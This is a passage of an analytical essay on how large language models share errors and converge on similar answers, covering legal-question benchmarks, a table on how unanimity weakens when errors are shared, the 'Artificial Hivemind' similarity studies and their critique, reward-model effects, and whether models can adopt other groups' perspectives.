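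*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right only 70 per cent of the time but made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 95 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models tested gave the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a vote can't show which one was right.

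We can calculate how much shared errors weaken the evidence from agreement between models. Suppose every question has two possible answers and each model is right 80 per cent of the time. In one case, the models' errors are independent, and in the other, half of each model's errors come from misconceptions that all the models share. In the second case, every model is wrong on the same 10 per cent of questions, and on the rest each is independently right eight times in nine.

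| Number of models, all giving the same answer | Chance they are right if errors are independent | Chance they are right if half of the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 86% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 73% |

If ten models share some errors, a unanimous answer is less reliable than one model's answer. At least one of the ten will usually get an ordinary question wrong, which prevents unanimity, but they all give the same wrong answer when they share a misconception. Real models' errors aren't so clearly either shared or separate, but asking more models can't remove an error they all share.

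This is also a problem for developers who use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

### Agreement where there is nothing to get right

Models also give similar replies when a question has no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies from each model to each request. They compared the replies using vectors that represent their meaning, and the average similarity between replies from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two models from Alibaba wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

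In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue that these measurements exaggerate the problem. Jiang's team compared the scores with those of replies to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer's team examined pairs of replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of them had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team measured the similarity of people's replies, but a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, did so for creative tasks and found people's responses much more varied than models'.

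Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 more recent models and found that 80.5 per cent used a river. Counting metaphors avoids having to choose a similarity threshold. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably made replies more diverse.

No observation could show that a river is a better metaphor for time than a candle, so the models' agreement must come from something other than the facts, such as a cliché in their training texts or similarities in their post-training.

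Post-training may make models more alike by rewarding one acceptable answer over another. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings of each of many replies and compared them with the scores of reward models, the networks that developers use to grade answers during training. The scores matched the human ratings less well when people considered the replies about equally good or disagreed about them. A model trained on such scores could learn to prefer one answer even though people had no common preference. Jiang's team didn't test whether such training made the models alike.

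### Adopting a perspective on request

A model's default answer may not show everything it can do. A historian can explain why the earth seemed motionless to Tycho without believing that it is. Similarly, a model may be able to answer as a Democrat, a Republican or a Chinese diplomat without being limited to any of their views. A model that accurately predicted each group's answers would meet part of Williams's requirement for an absolute conception.

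This is a good reason not to treat a model's default opinion as the limit of what it knows, but the models in these studies could only partly depart from their defaults. Santurkar and colleagues asked models to imitate 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models came somewhat closer to each group's views, but generally by similar amounts, so they still matched some groups much better than others. When Bladon and Bent asked Qwen which country was more justified and told it to answer as neutrally as possible, it favored China by about 4 to 1, down from about 22 to 1 without that instruction.

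A request can also call up only perspectives that the model has learned to tell apart. We could ask a model trained on the almanacs of 1600 for Kepler's view because Tycho's followers wrote something different. But if we asked a model trained on books from before 1878 for a painter's, a jockey's or a vet's account of a galloping horse, none of the accounts would put the legs in the right place. Similarly, asking a model to answer as an "expert in Colombian law" would help with a shared error only if the training text contained experts who got the point right.

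A stronger test would use a new poll that no model could have read about. We could ask a model to predict how several groups answered it, and separately ask the model in several languages for the facts on which those answers depend. If it predicted every group well and gave the same correct facts in each language, its default opinion would be weak evidence that it was confined to one perspective. If the facts it gave changed with the language, that would count against its having an objective model of reality, even if it could imitate every group.
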